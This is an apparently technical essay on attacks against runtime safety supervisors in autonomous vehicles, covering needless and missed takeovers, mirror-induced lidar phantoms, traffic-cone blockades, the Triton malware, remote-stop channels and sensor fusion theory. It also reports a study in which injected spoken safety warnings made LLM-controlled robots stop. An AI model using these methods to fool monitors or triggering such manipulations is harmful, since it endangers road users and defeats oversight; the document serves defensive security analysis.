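The analysis also needs a list of possible attackers. Breier and Hou include the vehicle's owner, who has unlimited access to it and may want to disable a safety monitor. A private owner tired of needless braking has a motive, just as fighter pilots might have turned off a rescue system that interfered too often. Another attacker might buy a spare unit of the same type and study it in a laboratory, which puts any secret shared by all the cars at risk.

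### What the supervisor removes

The next table compares what an attacker could achieve with the same access to each car.

| What the attacker controls | Without the supervisor | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| An object that the learned component overlooks | The car hits it | The car brakes, unless the monitor misses the object too |
| The learned component's software | Any kind of crash | Only harm that the takeover rule doesn't cover |
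| Advice from a remote assistant | Any manoeuvre the learned component accepts | Only manoeuvres that also pass the monitor's check |
| The network that leads directly to the brakes | Any braking command | Any braking command |

The first row shows the main benefit. Without the supervisor, fooling the learned component is enough to make the car hit an obstacle. With it, the attacker also has to defeat the monitor, the switch or the fallback during the same few seconds.

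The second row is just as valuable, because the supervisor checks the resulting command regardless of whether the intruder poisoned the training data, stole a password or exploited a bug. But if the supervisor enforces only a distance rule, malicious software could still drive the car into a closed lane.

The supervisor doesn't help at all in the last row, and other paths may undo the improvement in the first. Suppose that fooling the camera network scores 12 points, which means high feasibility, and that with the supervisor in place, fooling both the network and the monitor's lidar scores 22, which means low. If an attacker can also turn off the monitor through a service port and then fool the network, for a total of 13, the feasibility is still high. Under the standard's example rule, the easiest path determines the rating for the whole threat scenario.

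Breier and Hou looked at ten published attacks on car components. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four involved an attack on a cryptographic computation. Ten selected studies can't show how common each method is, but they suggest that an analyst should check the maintenance functions before the encryption.

### What the supervisor adds

Attacks that involve the supervisor can have four results. An attacker can cause a needless takeover or prevent a necessary one, both errors that the supervisor can also make by accident. An attacker can also exploit the fallback, which is what the car does after a takeover, for example by triggering a stop on a railway crossing. Finally, an attacker can control the car through the supervisor's privileged connection to the brakes and steering.

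| Added part | What an attacker needs | Possible results | Basic defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's sensors | Influence over what they measure | Needless or missed takeover | A second type of sensor, plausibility checks |
| Switch | Access to its network or service port | Missed takeover, entry | Isolation, no commands from outside the supervisor |
| Fallback | A way to trigger it at a chosen place | Misuse of the fallback | Responses that depend on location and traffic |
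| Remote-command channel | Stolen credentials or a weak check on the sender | Needless takeover, misuse of the fallback, entry | Authentication, few permitted commands |
| Update path | A way to get altered software or settings accepted | All four | Signed updates, gradual release, installation only when parked |
| Reset | A way to restart the supervisor or clear its alarm | Missed takeover, or a car that can't drive on | Release only when stationary, limits on restarts |

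Breier and Hou list a safety monitor's decisions and its calibration data among the assets to protect. In the example car, the calibration data includes the braking deceleration, set at 6 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 26.25 metres at 15 m/s. If an attacker changes this value to 12, the monitor calculates 16.9 metres and takes over too late. The car then hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h), even though the monitor's code is unchanged. If the attacker changes the value to 3, the calculated distance is 45 metres and the car keeps braking for obstacles when it still has ample room to stop. A signature on the program therefore has to cover its settings as well.

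If the supervisor takes four seconds to restart and the learned component keeps driving, the car covers 60 metres without protection, more than twice its stopping distance. An attacker who can force restarts can choose when that happens. If the brakes engage during a restart instead, the same attacker can stop the car. Braking is usually the better choice in city traffic, but the designer then has to treat every way of crashing the supervisor as a way of stopping the car.

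To misuse the fallback, an attacker may only need to trigger it at the right moment. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical glitch, as many as 440 drones attempted emergency landings in a river, and almost 350 were lost. No attack was involved, but an attacker able to trigger such landings would only have had to wait until the drones were over water.

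The security team can check that its list of attacks is complete by comparing it with the safety team's hazard analysis. In *SaSeVAL*, Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues (2021) derive possible failures by applying a set of words to each function: no, unintended, too early, too late, less, more, inverted and intermittent. For a takeover, "no" suggests a missed takeover, "unintended" a needless one, "less" brakes that respond too weakly, and "intermittent" control that keeps switching back and forth. In their example of a car approaching roadworks, the method produced 23 attack descriptions. They also point out that some harm arises only from malice and never appears in a hazard analysis. Entry through the supervisor is an obvious candidate, because only an attacker would deliberately look for a connection to the brakes.

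A supervisor's checks may also miss an attack elsewhere in the system. Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, put separate monitors on the sensor data and the controller of an automatic emergency brake. They argue that a monitor on one typically misses attacks on the other. For example, a monitor on the controller would detect no fault if the controller responded correctly to a false distance reading.

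### Remote commands and updates as ways in

Operators may need a remote stop to halt all the cars within minutes if a fault appears across the fleet. But anyone who gains control of the channel that triggers it can also halt them all.

This happened on Polish railways on the night of 25 to 26 August 2023, when unauthorised people sent the radio signal for an emergency stop to trains in the north-west of the country, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023). The brakes responded to the signal as designed. More than 20 trains near the city of Szczecin stopped, and traffic resumed about two and a half hours later (CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*). The next day, false signals stopped trains on another line.

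A similar weakness in trains can have worse effects. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* about weak authentication on the radio link between devices at the two ends of a train. An attacker could use the link to send brake commands that stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail. The equivalent in the car would be a single channel through which an attacker could cause both needless and missed takeovers.

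Designers can at least keep these two results apart. If the remote channel accepts only a command to stop, an attacker who controls the channel can't use it to cancel a takeover or release the brakes. Releasing the brakes can require a separate approval with stricter checks, since a delay in restarting is much less dangerous than a delay in stopping. The car should also apply its own rules about where to stop, so that a remote command doesn't leave it on a railway crossing.

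Whoever controls a machine's software updates may be able to stop it, even if it has no "stop" command. The Oslo transit operator Ruter tested two electric buses and reported the results in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The Dutch bus, made by VDL, couldn't receive software updates over the air. The Chinese bus, made by Yutong, could, and its manufacturer had access to the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

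electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports that Yutong denied that anyone could manipulate the steering, braking or acceleration through its software systems. The transport company Movia told Fortune (2025) that later findings showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, and that the issue affected all types of vehicle with such electronics. These statements are compatible with Ruter's narrower concern, because a bus without power stops even if nobody can steer it. No report describes anyone using the access in this way. For the threat analysis, access to the power supply counts as access to the fallback, whatever the manufacturer installed it for.

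Yutong has about 110,000 buses in 130 countries and regions, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. That figure doesn't show how many have the remote access Ruter found.

### The Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers

The best-documented attack on a supervisor took place in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant had separate safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, that were supposed to shut it down in an emergency. They had the same role as the car's supervisor, but they supervised conventional process control instead of a learned component. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved through the plant's office and industrial networks to the safety system, where they installed malware called Triton. The malware gave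 them complete remote control of the controllers.

The malware contained bugs, however. Several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down automatically, which led investigators to the intruders. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, which summarises an indictment, reports two such shutdowns. The indictment alleges that the malware was designed to let the plant operate unsafely while appearing normal. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

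The attackers entered through the safety system and apparently wanted to be able to cause missed takeovers, but they caused two needless takeovers instead. The plant was lucky that the malware was faulty, but it also helped that the safety controllers were fail-safe.

Disabling the safety controllers would not have caused an accident by itself. According to a US government analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, such controllers don't run the process, so the greater danger comes from combining this malware with an attack on the process. Disabling the car's supervisor wouldn't cause a crash by itself either, but the attacker may not need to do anything else, because the learned component makes mistakes of its own. Suppose that once in every 1,000 hours of driving, it makes a mistake that only the supervisor can correct. With 1,000 cars on the road, an attacker who had silently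 disabled every supervisor would wait about an hour for the first crash.

The FBI advises plant operators to keep safety controllers on an isolated network, in locked cabinets. It also recommends sending data out through a one-way connection and sounding an alarm whenever the physical key on a controller is in its programming position. Similarly, a car's supervisor could accept new software only when the car is parked and a technician has pressed a button inside it. At ten minutes a car, updating 1,000 cars this way would take about 167 hours of work.

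Making updates difficult also leaves known weaknesses in place longer. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that older, vulnerable versions were still in use.

### Average harm and the worst single event

To decide whether the supervisor is worth having, the designer has to weigh the attacks it prevents against the ones it makes possible. In the following invented figures, one unit of harm is the harm done by one serious crash, and probabilities are per car per year.

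| Result of an attack | Chance | Harm each time | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the supervisor: crash | 0.010 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| With it: missed takeover | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 |
| With it: needless takeover | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| With it: misuse of the fallback | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| With it: entry through the supervisor | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The supervisor reduces expected harm per car from 0.010 to 0.0012 units a year, or from 10 to 1.2 units a year across 1,000 cars.

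Suppose all 1,000 cars obey the same remote stop channel, and an attacker has a 0.0005 chance of compromising it each year, an average of once in 2,000 years. If the attack makes every car stop needlessly, at 0.1 units of harm per stop, it causes 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05 units a year, which raises the fleet's total from 1.20 to 1.25. On average, the supervisor still prevents almost nine-tenths of the harm.

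But if the attack happens, it immediately causes as much harm as the fleet would suffer in ten years without a supervisor. The actual harm could be greater, since the stopped cars would all block the roads at the same time, as in Wuhan.

An average also fails to register some of the best improvements. Suppose the operator divides the fleet into ten groups of 100 cars, each with its own channel and keys, and each channel has the same 0.0005 chance of compromise. One attack now costs 10 units, but there are ten channels to attack, so the expected cost is still 0.05. The division has reduced the worst event by a factor of ten without changing the average. (It has done so only if the channels are truly separate. If one administrator's password opens all ten, the worst event still costs 100 units.)

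Looking only at the worst event would be equally misleading, because an event that will probably never happen would count against a supervisor that prevents almost nine crashes a year. In this example, the added harm would cancel out the benefit only if the chance of compromising the channel reached about 0.088 a year, or once in 11 years.

The 0.0005 is also less certain than the number of cars on the channel, which the operator can look up. It is a guess, and with few past attacks to count, it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Breier and Hou make a related distinction for hardware attacks when they ask separately whether an attack affects only one unit or extends to others. If it extends to others and its impact is major or severe, they require test results before anyone may rely on the hardware's resistance.

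The cars probably all receive their driving software from the same source, so the fleet had a shared weakness even before the supervisor was added. The comparison so far leaves this out and therefore understates the supervisor's benefit. Without a supervisor, an attacker who controlled that source might crash all 1,000 cars, for a loss of 1,000 units. A working supervisor could turn many of those crashes into stops, and if it did so for all of them, the loss would be 100 units. The supervisor would then reduce the worst-case loss as well as the average loss, provided that its own software doesn't come through the same update path.

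## Attacks that cause needless takeovers

A needless takeover is usually easier for an attacker to cause than a missed one, because the attacker doesn't also have to deceive the learned component. The attacker only has to satisfy the takeover rule, which at 15 m/s means making an obstacle appear less than 26.25 metres ahead. Even a bug-free supervisor that the attacker can't tamper with will then brake, because braking is the correct response to that measurement.

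Extra sensors can make these attacks easier. If either lidar or radar can trigger the brakes, an attacker who wants to stop the car can choose which one to deceive. Random false alarms can happen anywhere, but an attacker can choose to stop a car at a railway crossing or outside a fire station, and then stop the next car there too.

A car also stops for a real object in its lane, as it should, so security researchers look for cases in which the lane is clear and a sensible driver would keep going.

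### Boxes beside an empty lane

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in planning software. Their attacker can only add ordinary things to the car's surroundings, such as a cardboard box, a parked bicycle, a pedestrian or another car, and can't tamper with its software or sensors. Everything added must respect normal traffic rules.

Wan and colleagues gave their testing tool, PlanFuzz, a set of rules that define an unnecessary stop. Each rule names a driving situation, limits where objects may be, and states what the car should do. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside the lane. PlanFuzz moves objects around within these limits, measures how close the planner's code came to deciding to stop, and then varies the most promising arrangements. It took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, while a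 general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

The team tested PlanFuzz on three open-source planners, two from versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo and one from Autoware. PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Seven could leave the car stopped permanently, one could keep it from changing lanes and so from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. One flaw was probably an ordinary bug, and the other eight came from overcautious settings or logic. All three planners used hand-written rules, so an attacker would not need to fool a neural network. A supervisor built from similar rules could have similar flaws.

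In the Autoware case, the cause was a safety buffer of 1.2 metres that the planner kept between the car and any obstacle on either side. A car about 2 metres wide therefore needed a gap of about 4.4 metres, although a city lane may be only 2.7 metres wide. Two boxes well off the road could make the planner treat an empty lane as blocked.

PlanFuzz fed the exact positions of imaginary objects into the planners, so the nine flaws are findings about software. Wan and colleagues then reproduced three of them in a driving simulator with the complete driving system running. The simulated Autoware car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. As a physical check, they drove a car by hand along a marked lane in a car park, with a box and a rubbish bin as obstacles, and ran Autoware on the recorded sensor data. Autoware decided to stop in every frame, but it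 was not controlling the car. The software versions tested are now old, so the results don't show whether current planners have the same weaknesses.

### Phantom obstacles in a mirror

More recently, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used roadside mirrors to make the lidar on a moving car detect obstacles that weren't there. A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, assuming the pulse travelled in a straight line. If a mirror diverts the pulse to a real surface and back, the lidar places that surface somewhere behind the mirror. The attacker needs access to the roadside but no electronics, and the mirrors in the experiment cost about $60.

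The test car was a Kia Soul running Autoware at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board. Autoware's object detector classified the phantom as a vehicle with up to 74 per cent confidence. The car stopped whenever the attack succeeded. At one mirror angle, the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres of the mirrors, and the car braked very abruptly.

In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in simulation with Autoware driving. The planner stopped the car in all 20 attack runs, and in none of the 20 runs in which the mirror was present but its reflection was switched off. Every halt lasted less than two seconds, but when the researchers added a following car that reacted after 1.75 seconds, it hit the first car in all five attack runs. These collisions happened in a turn where the car slowed to about 2 m/s even when undisturbed, so they don't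 indicate how severe a crash at city speed would be.

Perception Simplex would probably brake for such a phantom too, because the laser returns are genuine and only their apparent position is wrong.

Both mirror experiments used open-source software that relied on lidar to detect obstacles. A robotaxi that also uses cameras and radar may respond differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes how fake lidar objects can lead to braking, but only where lidar outweighs the other sensors.

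### False warnings and missing data

If a machine listens for spoken warnings, an attacker can use them as another trigger. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested four commercial and open models, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, as the decision-maker for a simulated household robot. The attacker added a plausible safety warning of a few words to the transcript of what the robot heard. The attack's success rate varied widely between models and conditions, and reached 98.3 per cent in longer conversations.

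Steinberg and Gal also tried seven sets of instructions as defences. Every set that reduced the attack's success also made the robot respond less to genuine hazards. The models mostly dismissed warnings about hazards that would have been visible in the camera image. They were more likely to accept a warning about an overheating motor, which the camera could not detect.

Missing data can also trigger a needless takeover. Stübler, Amodei and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Denial of Service Attacks on Autonomous Driving Software*, flooded a commercial satellite-positioning unit with network traffic on a test bench. The unit's update rate fell to about half of normal with one attacking laptop and to about 5 per cent with two, and the longest gaps between updates lasted seconds. In a separate test, a flood barely slowed the driving software. No vehicle was involved, but a supervisor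 that brakes whenever its position data is half a second old would have braked during the longest gaps.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco and Denver

The clearest evidence about commercial robotaxis comes from protests in San Francisco. In July 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet disabled Waymo's and Cruise's cars, as Taylor reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (2023). Mission Local followed four members one Saturday night that month as they set out on bicycles at about 9:30 p.m. and reached their third car by 10:40. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports that the group had carried out dozens of such protests by September, and that a car could stay frozen until somebody came to remove the cone.

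California's regulator voted 3–1 in August to let both companies carry passengers at all hours, the expansion the protesters had opposed. Neither company answered questions about why a cone disables the cars, LAist reported, so outsiders can't tell whether a supervisor, the learned perception or a check for blocked sensors was responsible. Stopping is a defensible response to an unknown object on the bonnet, but with no driver to remove it, the car has to wait for someone else to do so.

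Cones still worked three years later. A man in Denver has trapped Waymo cars more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) describes how he stops his own car in front of a Waymo, sets out cones that the Waymo treats as the edge of a no-go zone, and throws eggs at it. Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office said it didn't believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage.

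If Waymo programmed its cars to pass cones more readily, they would be harder to trap but more likely to enter work zones. In the same month that the Denver incidents became news, Waymo recalled its fleet because cars had driven into freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

### The collision behind a needless stop

Suppose the example car brakes for a phantom while another car follows 10 metres behind. Both travel at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². The driver behind reacts after one second.

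During that second the example car covers 12 metres and slows to 9 m/s, while the follower covers 15 metres at full speed. The gap has shrunk to 7 metres and the follower is 6 m/s faster. From then on both cars slow at the same rate, so the follower stays 6 m/s faster and closes the gap in 7/6 seconds. The cars collide about 2.2 seconds after the braking began, at a closing speed of 6 m/s (22 km/h).

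When both vehicles brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least its speed multiplied by its driver's reaction time to avoid a collision. Here that is 15 metres, and many drivers leave less.

However, the attack works only if the phantom lasts long enough. If the supervisor detected the mistake after one second and released the brakes, the example car would continue at 9 m/s. The follower would slow to the same speed within another second, and the gap would never fall below 4 metres. Detecting a false alarm quickly therefore helps a good deal even after braking has started.

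### Confirmation by a second sensor

One defence is to brake only if another sensor also detects the obstacle. Yahia and colleagues pointed a thermal camera at the place where the lidar showed a vehicle and found no heat source. But hot weather reduces the contrast in a thermal image, and rain or dirt can cover the lens. Ordinary cameras are also less reliable at night. If the car brakes only for lidar obstacles that a camera confirms, it will ignore a real obstacle that is too dark for the camera to detect, and an attacker can exploit that as well.

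MirrorGuard instead looks for inconsistencies within the lidar data. The phantom object created by a mirror always appears behind a flat, opaque surface that should have hidden it, and two reflections make it dimmer than its surroundings. On recordings from the attack on the real car, the software removed 96 per cent of the phantom's points and kept 99.99 per cent of the other points. In the main simulated driving tests, it prevented every stop and rear-end collision.

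MirrorGuard passes most measurements on within 0.13 seconds, but it holds suspect ones for 0.73 seconds while it checks them. If a real obstacle is among the suspect points, the extra 0.6 seconds adds 9 metres to the stopping distance of a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The method also works only if the phantom appears in several successive scans. In simulation it worked at up to 30 km/h, but at 35 km/h, still slower than the car in this example, it missed the phantom in one of five runs at each of two mirror angles.

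Confirmation also has to come from something the attacker doesn't already control. Steinberg and Gal found that two different warnings were two to four times as effective as the same warning repeated, apparently because the models treated the variety as corroboration, even though both warnings came through one microphone. Protection depends on how many separate sensors or channels an attacker would have to deceive, not on how many alarms those channels produce.

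### Braking in stages

A supervisor can also brake gently at first and brake hard only if the obstacle is still detected a second later. The next table compares four responses for the example car and the same follower, 10 metres behind with a reaction time of one second. It assumes the alarm persists, and the stopping distances include the half-second delay before braking.

| Response to an unconfirmed obstacle | Stopping distance | What happens to the follower |
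|---|---|---|
| Brake at 6 m/s² at once | 26.25 m | Hits the car at 6 m/s |
| Brake at 3 m/s² for one second, then at 6 m/s² | 33 m | Stops 1.75 m short |
| Brake at 3 m/s² throughout | 45 m | Never gets closer than 7 m |
| Hold the speed for one second, then brake at 6 m/s² | 41.25 m | Hits the car at 6 m/s |

Braking in two stages allows one second for confirmation and adds 6.75 metres to the stopping distance, compared with 15 metres if the car simply waited for that second. It also turns on the brake lights early. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react still hits the car, but at 6 m/s instead of 9 m/s.

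The gentle stage is available only if the obstacle first appears at least 33 metres away. If it appears closer, the supervisor has to brake hard immediately, because the obstacle may be real. An attacker can therefore trigger hard braking with a phantom that appears late, as the phantom did at one of the mirror angles in the Kia test.

### Resuming after a stop

The simulated Autoware car in front of the boxes had no way to resolve its uncertainty. Apollo limited how long a car would wait at a stop sign, but Wan and colleagues found that parked bicycles could defeat those limits.

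They suggest varying the safety margin with speed. At 1 m/s the example car needs only about 0.6 metres to stop, so it could creep between two boxes with much less than 1.2 metres on each side. Creeping forward also lets the sensors view an obstacle from new angles. In the MirrorGuard simulations, the visible part of the phantom shrank as the car approached, whereas a real box would have stayed where it was.

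However, creeping forward is dangerous after a collision, when somebody may be under the car, as in the Cruise case. It is also the wrong response if the supervisor took over because the learned component was sending strange commands, since resuming could return control to an intruder. The rule for resuming therefore has to depend on the reason for the takeover. The car can continue slowly if it stopped for an obstacle that has since disappeared, but after a suspected software compromise it should stay stopped until someone has checked it.

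### Limits on repeated takeovers

If a car has stopped needlessly three times in an hour, its operator may be tempted to let it ignore the next alarm. An attacker could therefore use three harmless phantoms to get the protection switched off before a real hazard, so that a necessary takeover doesn't happen.

Limiting the speed is safer than changing the takeover rule. At 7.5 m/s, a follower 10 metres behind with a reaction time of one second stops 2.5 metres short of the example car, even if the car brakes needlessly at 6 m/s². The operator can also send the car along another street. Either way, the attacker has used three phantoms to make the service worse but has gained no opportunity to cause a crash.

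### Alerts when many cars stop together

The operator, unlike a single car, can see whether other cars are also having trouble. At the random error rate assumed earlier, a fleet of 1,000 cars makes about 36 needless stops an hour. If these were spread evenly over 2,000 junctions, three would happen at the same junction within an hour only about once in three weeks. Three stops at one junction within an hour are therefore a good reason for someone to look at the camera images.

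Real false alarms cluster around reflective buildings and steam vents, so the operator would have to set the alert threshold for each place from its own history. The alert also doesn't protect the first three cars, and an attacker can exploit the response to it. If the operator diverts the fleet, a few false stops are enough to clear a street of robotaxis. If the system automatically relaxes the takeover rule everywhere, those stops weaken this safeguard in every car. The alert should therefore go to a person who can change routes but not the braking threshold.

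### When a needless stop is the greater harm

Designers can defend a cautious supervisor by arguing that a needless stop is always better than a crash. This is true for a single car on a slow street with nobody close behind. The stops in Denver cost Waymo about $2,000, while failing to detect a pedestrian could kill someone.

But a stop can cause a crash. In August 2026, a human driver hit the back of a Waymo in Denver that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. The driver received a citation for following too closely (Metzger, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, 2026). The stop was justified and the human driver was at fault, but the people in both cars still felt the impact. An attacker who triggers a needless stop can rely on some drivers following too closely.

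These attacks may also harm people who are nowhere near the car. San Francisco's fire department told reporters in 2023 that it had logged more than 60 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023). In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator was still pressing developers about cars that obstruct emergency services, as Leong reported in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (2026). These reports don't describe attacks, but an attacker who can stop a car at will could stop one in front of a fire station.

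Even when each needless stop does less harm than a crash, braking isn't automatically the better choice. Take the earlier figures of one unit of harm for a crash and 0.1 for a needless stop. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, braking is better when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.1

which means when p is above one in 11. With a lorry close behind, a needless stop might do 0.5 units of harm, and the threshold rises to one in three. At a junction where somebody keeps producing phantoms, most alarms may fall below it. The supervisor still can't ignore them, because a pedestrian may step out at the same junction. Approaching at 7.5 m/s instead of 15 reduces the harm from both kinds of error, and the passengers arrive later.

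## Attacks that keep the supervisor from seeing danger

To keep a supervisor from braking, an attacker has to make a dangerous state look safe. Suppose the example car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 20 metres from a stationary lorry, which is less than its stopping distance of 26.25 metres. If falsified sensor data puts the lorry 80 metres away, the supervisor leaves the learned component in control, even though the supervisor's software is intact and its takeover rule is correct. The car then crashes if the learned component has also failed to detect the lorry, or if an intruder controls that component.

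### The premise about measurements

Hobbs and colleagues define the core of a supervisor as a mathematical function that takes the machine's state and the command requested by the main controller, and outputs the command that the machine carries out. The safety proofs are about this function. But a car's computer has to estimate the state from sensor readings, and the proofs hold only if the estimate is good enough.

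Engineers usually deal with sensor errors in two ways. If a distance sensor is always accurate to within half a metre, they add half a metre to the threshold, so the supervisor brakes at 26.75 metres. If larger errors occur at random and at a known rate, engineers calculate how often the supervisor will fail.

Neither method works against an attacker. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) made this point for control systems in general. An attacker may be able to shift a reading by 60 metres as easily as by half a metre, and can do it exactly when the lorry is there. The error therefore has no known bound and no meaningful rate.

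*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, by Yasser Al-Eryani (October 2026), addresses this problem for runtime assurance. Every version of the guarantee that Al-Eryani knows of assumes that the monitor's estimate is exact or that its errors are random. In Perception Simplex, Bansal and colleagues similarly assume that the data passed between the parts of their system is always fresh and valid.

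### What authentication guarantees

One remedy is to authenticate the sensors. Each sensor attaches a cryptographic code to its messages, and the monitor rejects any message without a valid code. This keeps an intruder on the car's network from inventing or altering readings. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) simulates a vehicle following a set path while an attacker controls the data from all three of its sensors. Without authentication, a stealthy attack could force the vehicle off the path. Authenticating one message in ten was enough to keep control of the vehicle acceptable.

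However, the code protects only the message, so it can't detect an attack that falsifies the measurement before the message is created. The mirrors that stopped the Kia returned real laser light to a working lidar, which would have attached a valid code to the phantom's position. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which Nashimoto and colleagues used magnetic and acoustic signals to falsify the readings of three sensors in a specific sequence. The device combined these readings to estimate its tilt, and the researchers could control that estimate.

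An attacker can also cause a reading that is authentic and accurate. In the mobile networks that Al-Eryani studies, a phone may accurately report conditions that its owner has deliberately created. If the owner generates real extra traffic, the monitor measures it correctly and can respond. The equivalent for a car is a real box placed in the road. In a simulation, the supervised network stayed safe with up to two extra sessions per period in one cell, the area that one set of antennas serves. It failed at five because the fallback could not handle that much traffic. Al-Eryani's theorem concerns the harder case, in which the readings no longer match the system's actual state.

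### Outvoting a false distance

Suppose three perfectly accurate sensors measure the distance to the lorry, which is 20 metres away. If an attacker changes one reading to 80 metres, the other two still show 20, and the supervisor can discard the false one. With only two sensors, one would show 20 and the other 80, and the supervisor couldn't tell which reading to discard.

Yang and Lv (2021) prove in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that if N sensors measure the gap to the car ahead and an attacker falsifies q of them, the true gap can be recovered only if q is less than N/2. A car therefore needs three sensors to withstand one false reading and five to withstand two.

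Real readings never agree exactly, so Yang and Lv find the N − q readings that lie closest to their own average, and use that average. If every uncompromised sensor is accurate to within half a metre, the result is at most 1.5 metres off, whatever the attacker does. With three sensors, one of them compromised, taking the middle reading is better. That reading either comes from an uncompromised sensor or lies between the readings of two uncompromised sensors, so it is at most half a metre off. For example, suppose the lorry is at 25 metres, the uncompromised sensors read 24.5 and 25.5, and the attacker chooses 26.4. The closest pair averages 25.95 metres, while the middle reading is 25.5.

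A majority vote can tolerate only so many wrong readings, whether they come from ordinary faults or attacks. If fog disables the lidar while an attacker falsifies the camera's reading, two of the three readings are wrong, and the majority may be wrong too. Sensors that one action can falsify together also have to count as one sensor. In a car with two identical lidars and a radar, a single mirror might falsify both lidar readings, which would then outvote the radar.

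An attacker may also switch targets. Yang and Lv allow for this as long as fewer than half the readings are false at any moment. They argue that a laser beam, for instance, may be too narrow to affect more than one camera at a time. They tested their method only in numerical examples.

### Sensors that measure different things

A monitor can also combine different kinds of measurement over time. If the distance to a stationary lorry falls from 30 to 28.5 metres in a tenth of a second, the car must be travelling at 15 m/s. The monitor can therefore calculate speed from distance readings, but not distance from speed readings alone.

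A system is observable if its state can be determined from its readings over time and a model of how it moves. It is k-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any k measurement channels. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that the state can be recovered despite q corrupted channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

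The factor of two comes from the same ambiguity as in the two-sensor case. If four sensors measure the distance and an attacker changes two of the readings from 20 to 80 metres, the supervisor has two readings of each value and cannot determine which pair is corrupted. To resolve the ambiguity, the system must have enough information left after losing both pairs.

Shoukry and Tabuada's example is a small ground vehicle with a satellite receiver that measures position, two wheel encoders that measure speed, and an inertial unit that measures heading and rate of turn. The vehicle can withstand an attack on either encoder, because the other encoder and the changes in position both give the true speed. It can't withstand a false position reading, because no other sensor measures position. In simulation, it completed a square course while the attack alternated between the encoders.

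By the same reasoning, a car with two distance sensors and a wheel-speed sensor can't withstand even one false distance reading. Removing both distance sensors leaves only the speed, so the car is not 2-sparse observable. If one distance reading is always 60 metres too long, it still falls at the right rate for the car's speed. The supervisor therefore can't use the wheel sensor to tell which distance reading is false, however long it waits. A third distance sensor would solve the problem, but a second wheel sensor would not, because it would also measure only speed.

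### Al-Eryani's condition for a supervisor

Shoukry and Tabuada's theorem is about estimating a state. Al-Eryani asks when a supervisor can still prevent overload in a model of a mobile network where a learned controller moves traffic between cells. The monitor leaves the learned controller in control as long as the network is in the trigger set, a region inside the recoverable set.

The theorem concerns a monitor that takes over only after the state has left the trigger set. Such a monitor keeps the system safe whatever the learned controller does and whichever q channels an attacker corrupts, if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The theorem assumes that the measurements have no noise, the supervisor reacts instantly and the attacker always corrupts the same channels. The "only if" half also assumes that the learned controller can push the system into the dangerous state that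 the monitor can't detect.

If the system is 2q-sparse observable, the monitor can calculate the true state and the usual safety proof applies. If it isn't, Al-Eryani constructs two histories with identical readings. In one, the network stays well inside the trigger set, and in the other it becomes overloaded. Because the readings are identical, a monitor that doesn't intervene in the harmless history can't intervene in the dangerous one either, however good its software is.

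The main example is a ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, six based on phone reports and two on base-station counters. The system can withstand one corrupted channel. Al-Eryani simulated an attack on two channels against a monitor that selected the harmless explanation. The load left the safe set at step 16 and, in this simplified model, grew to more than 50 times the overload limit. The monitor never took over, and its own estimate moved closer to normal as the load grew.

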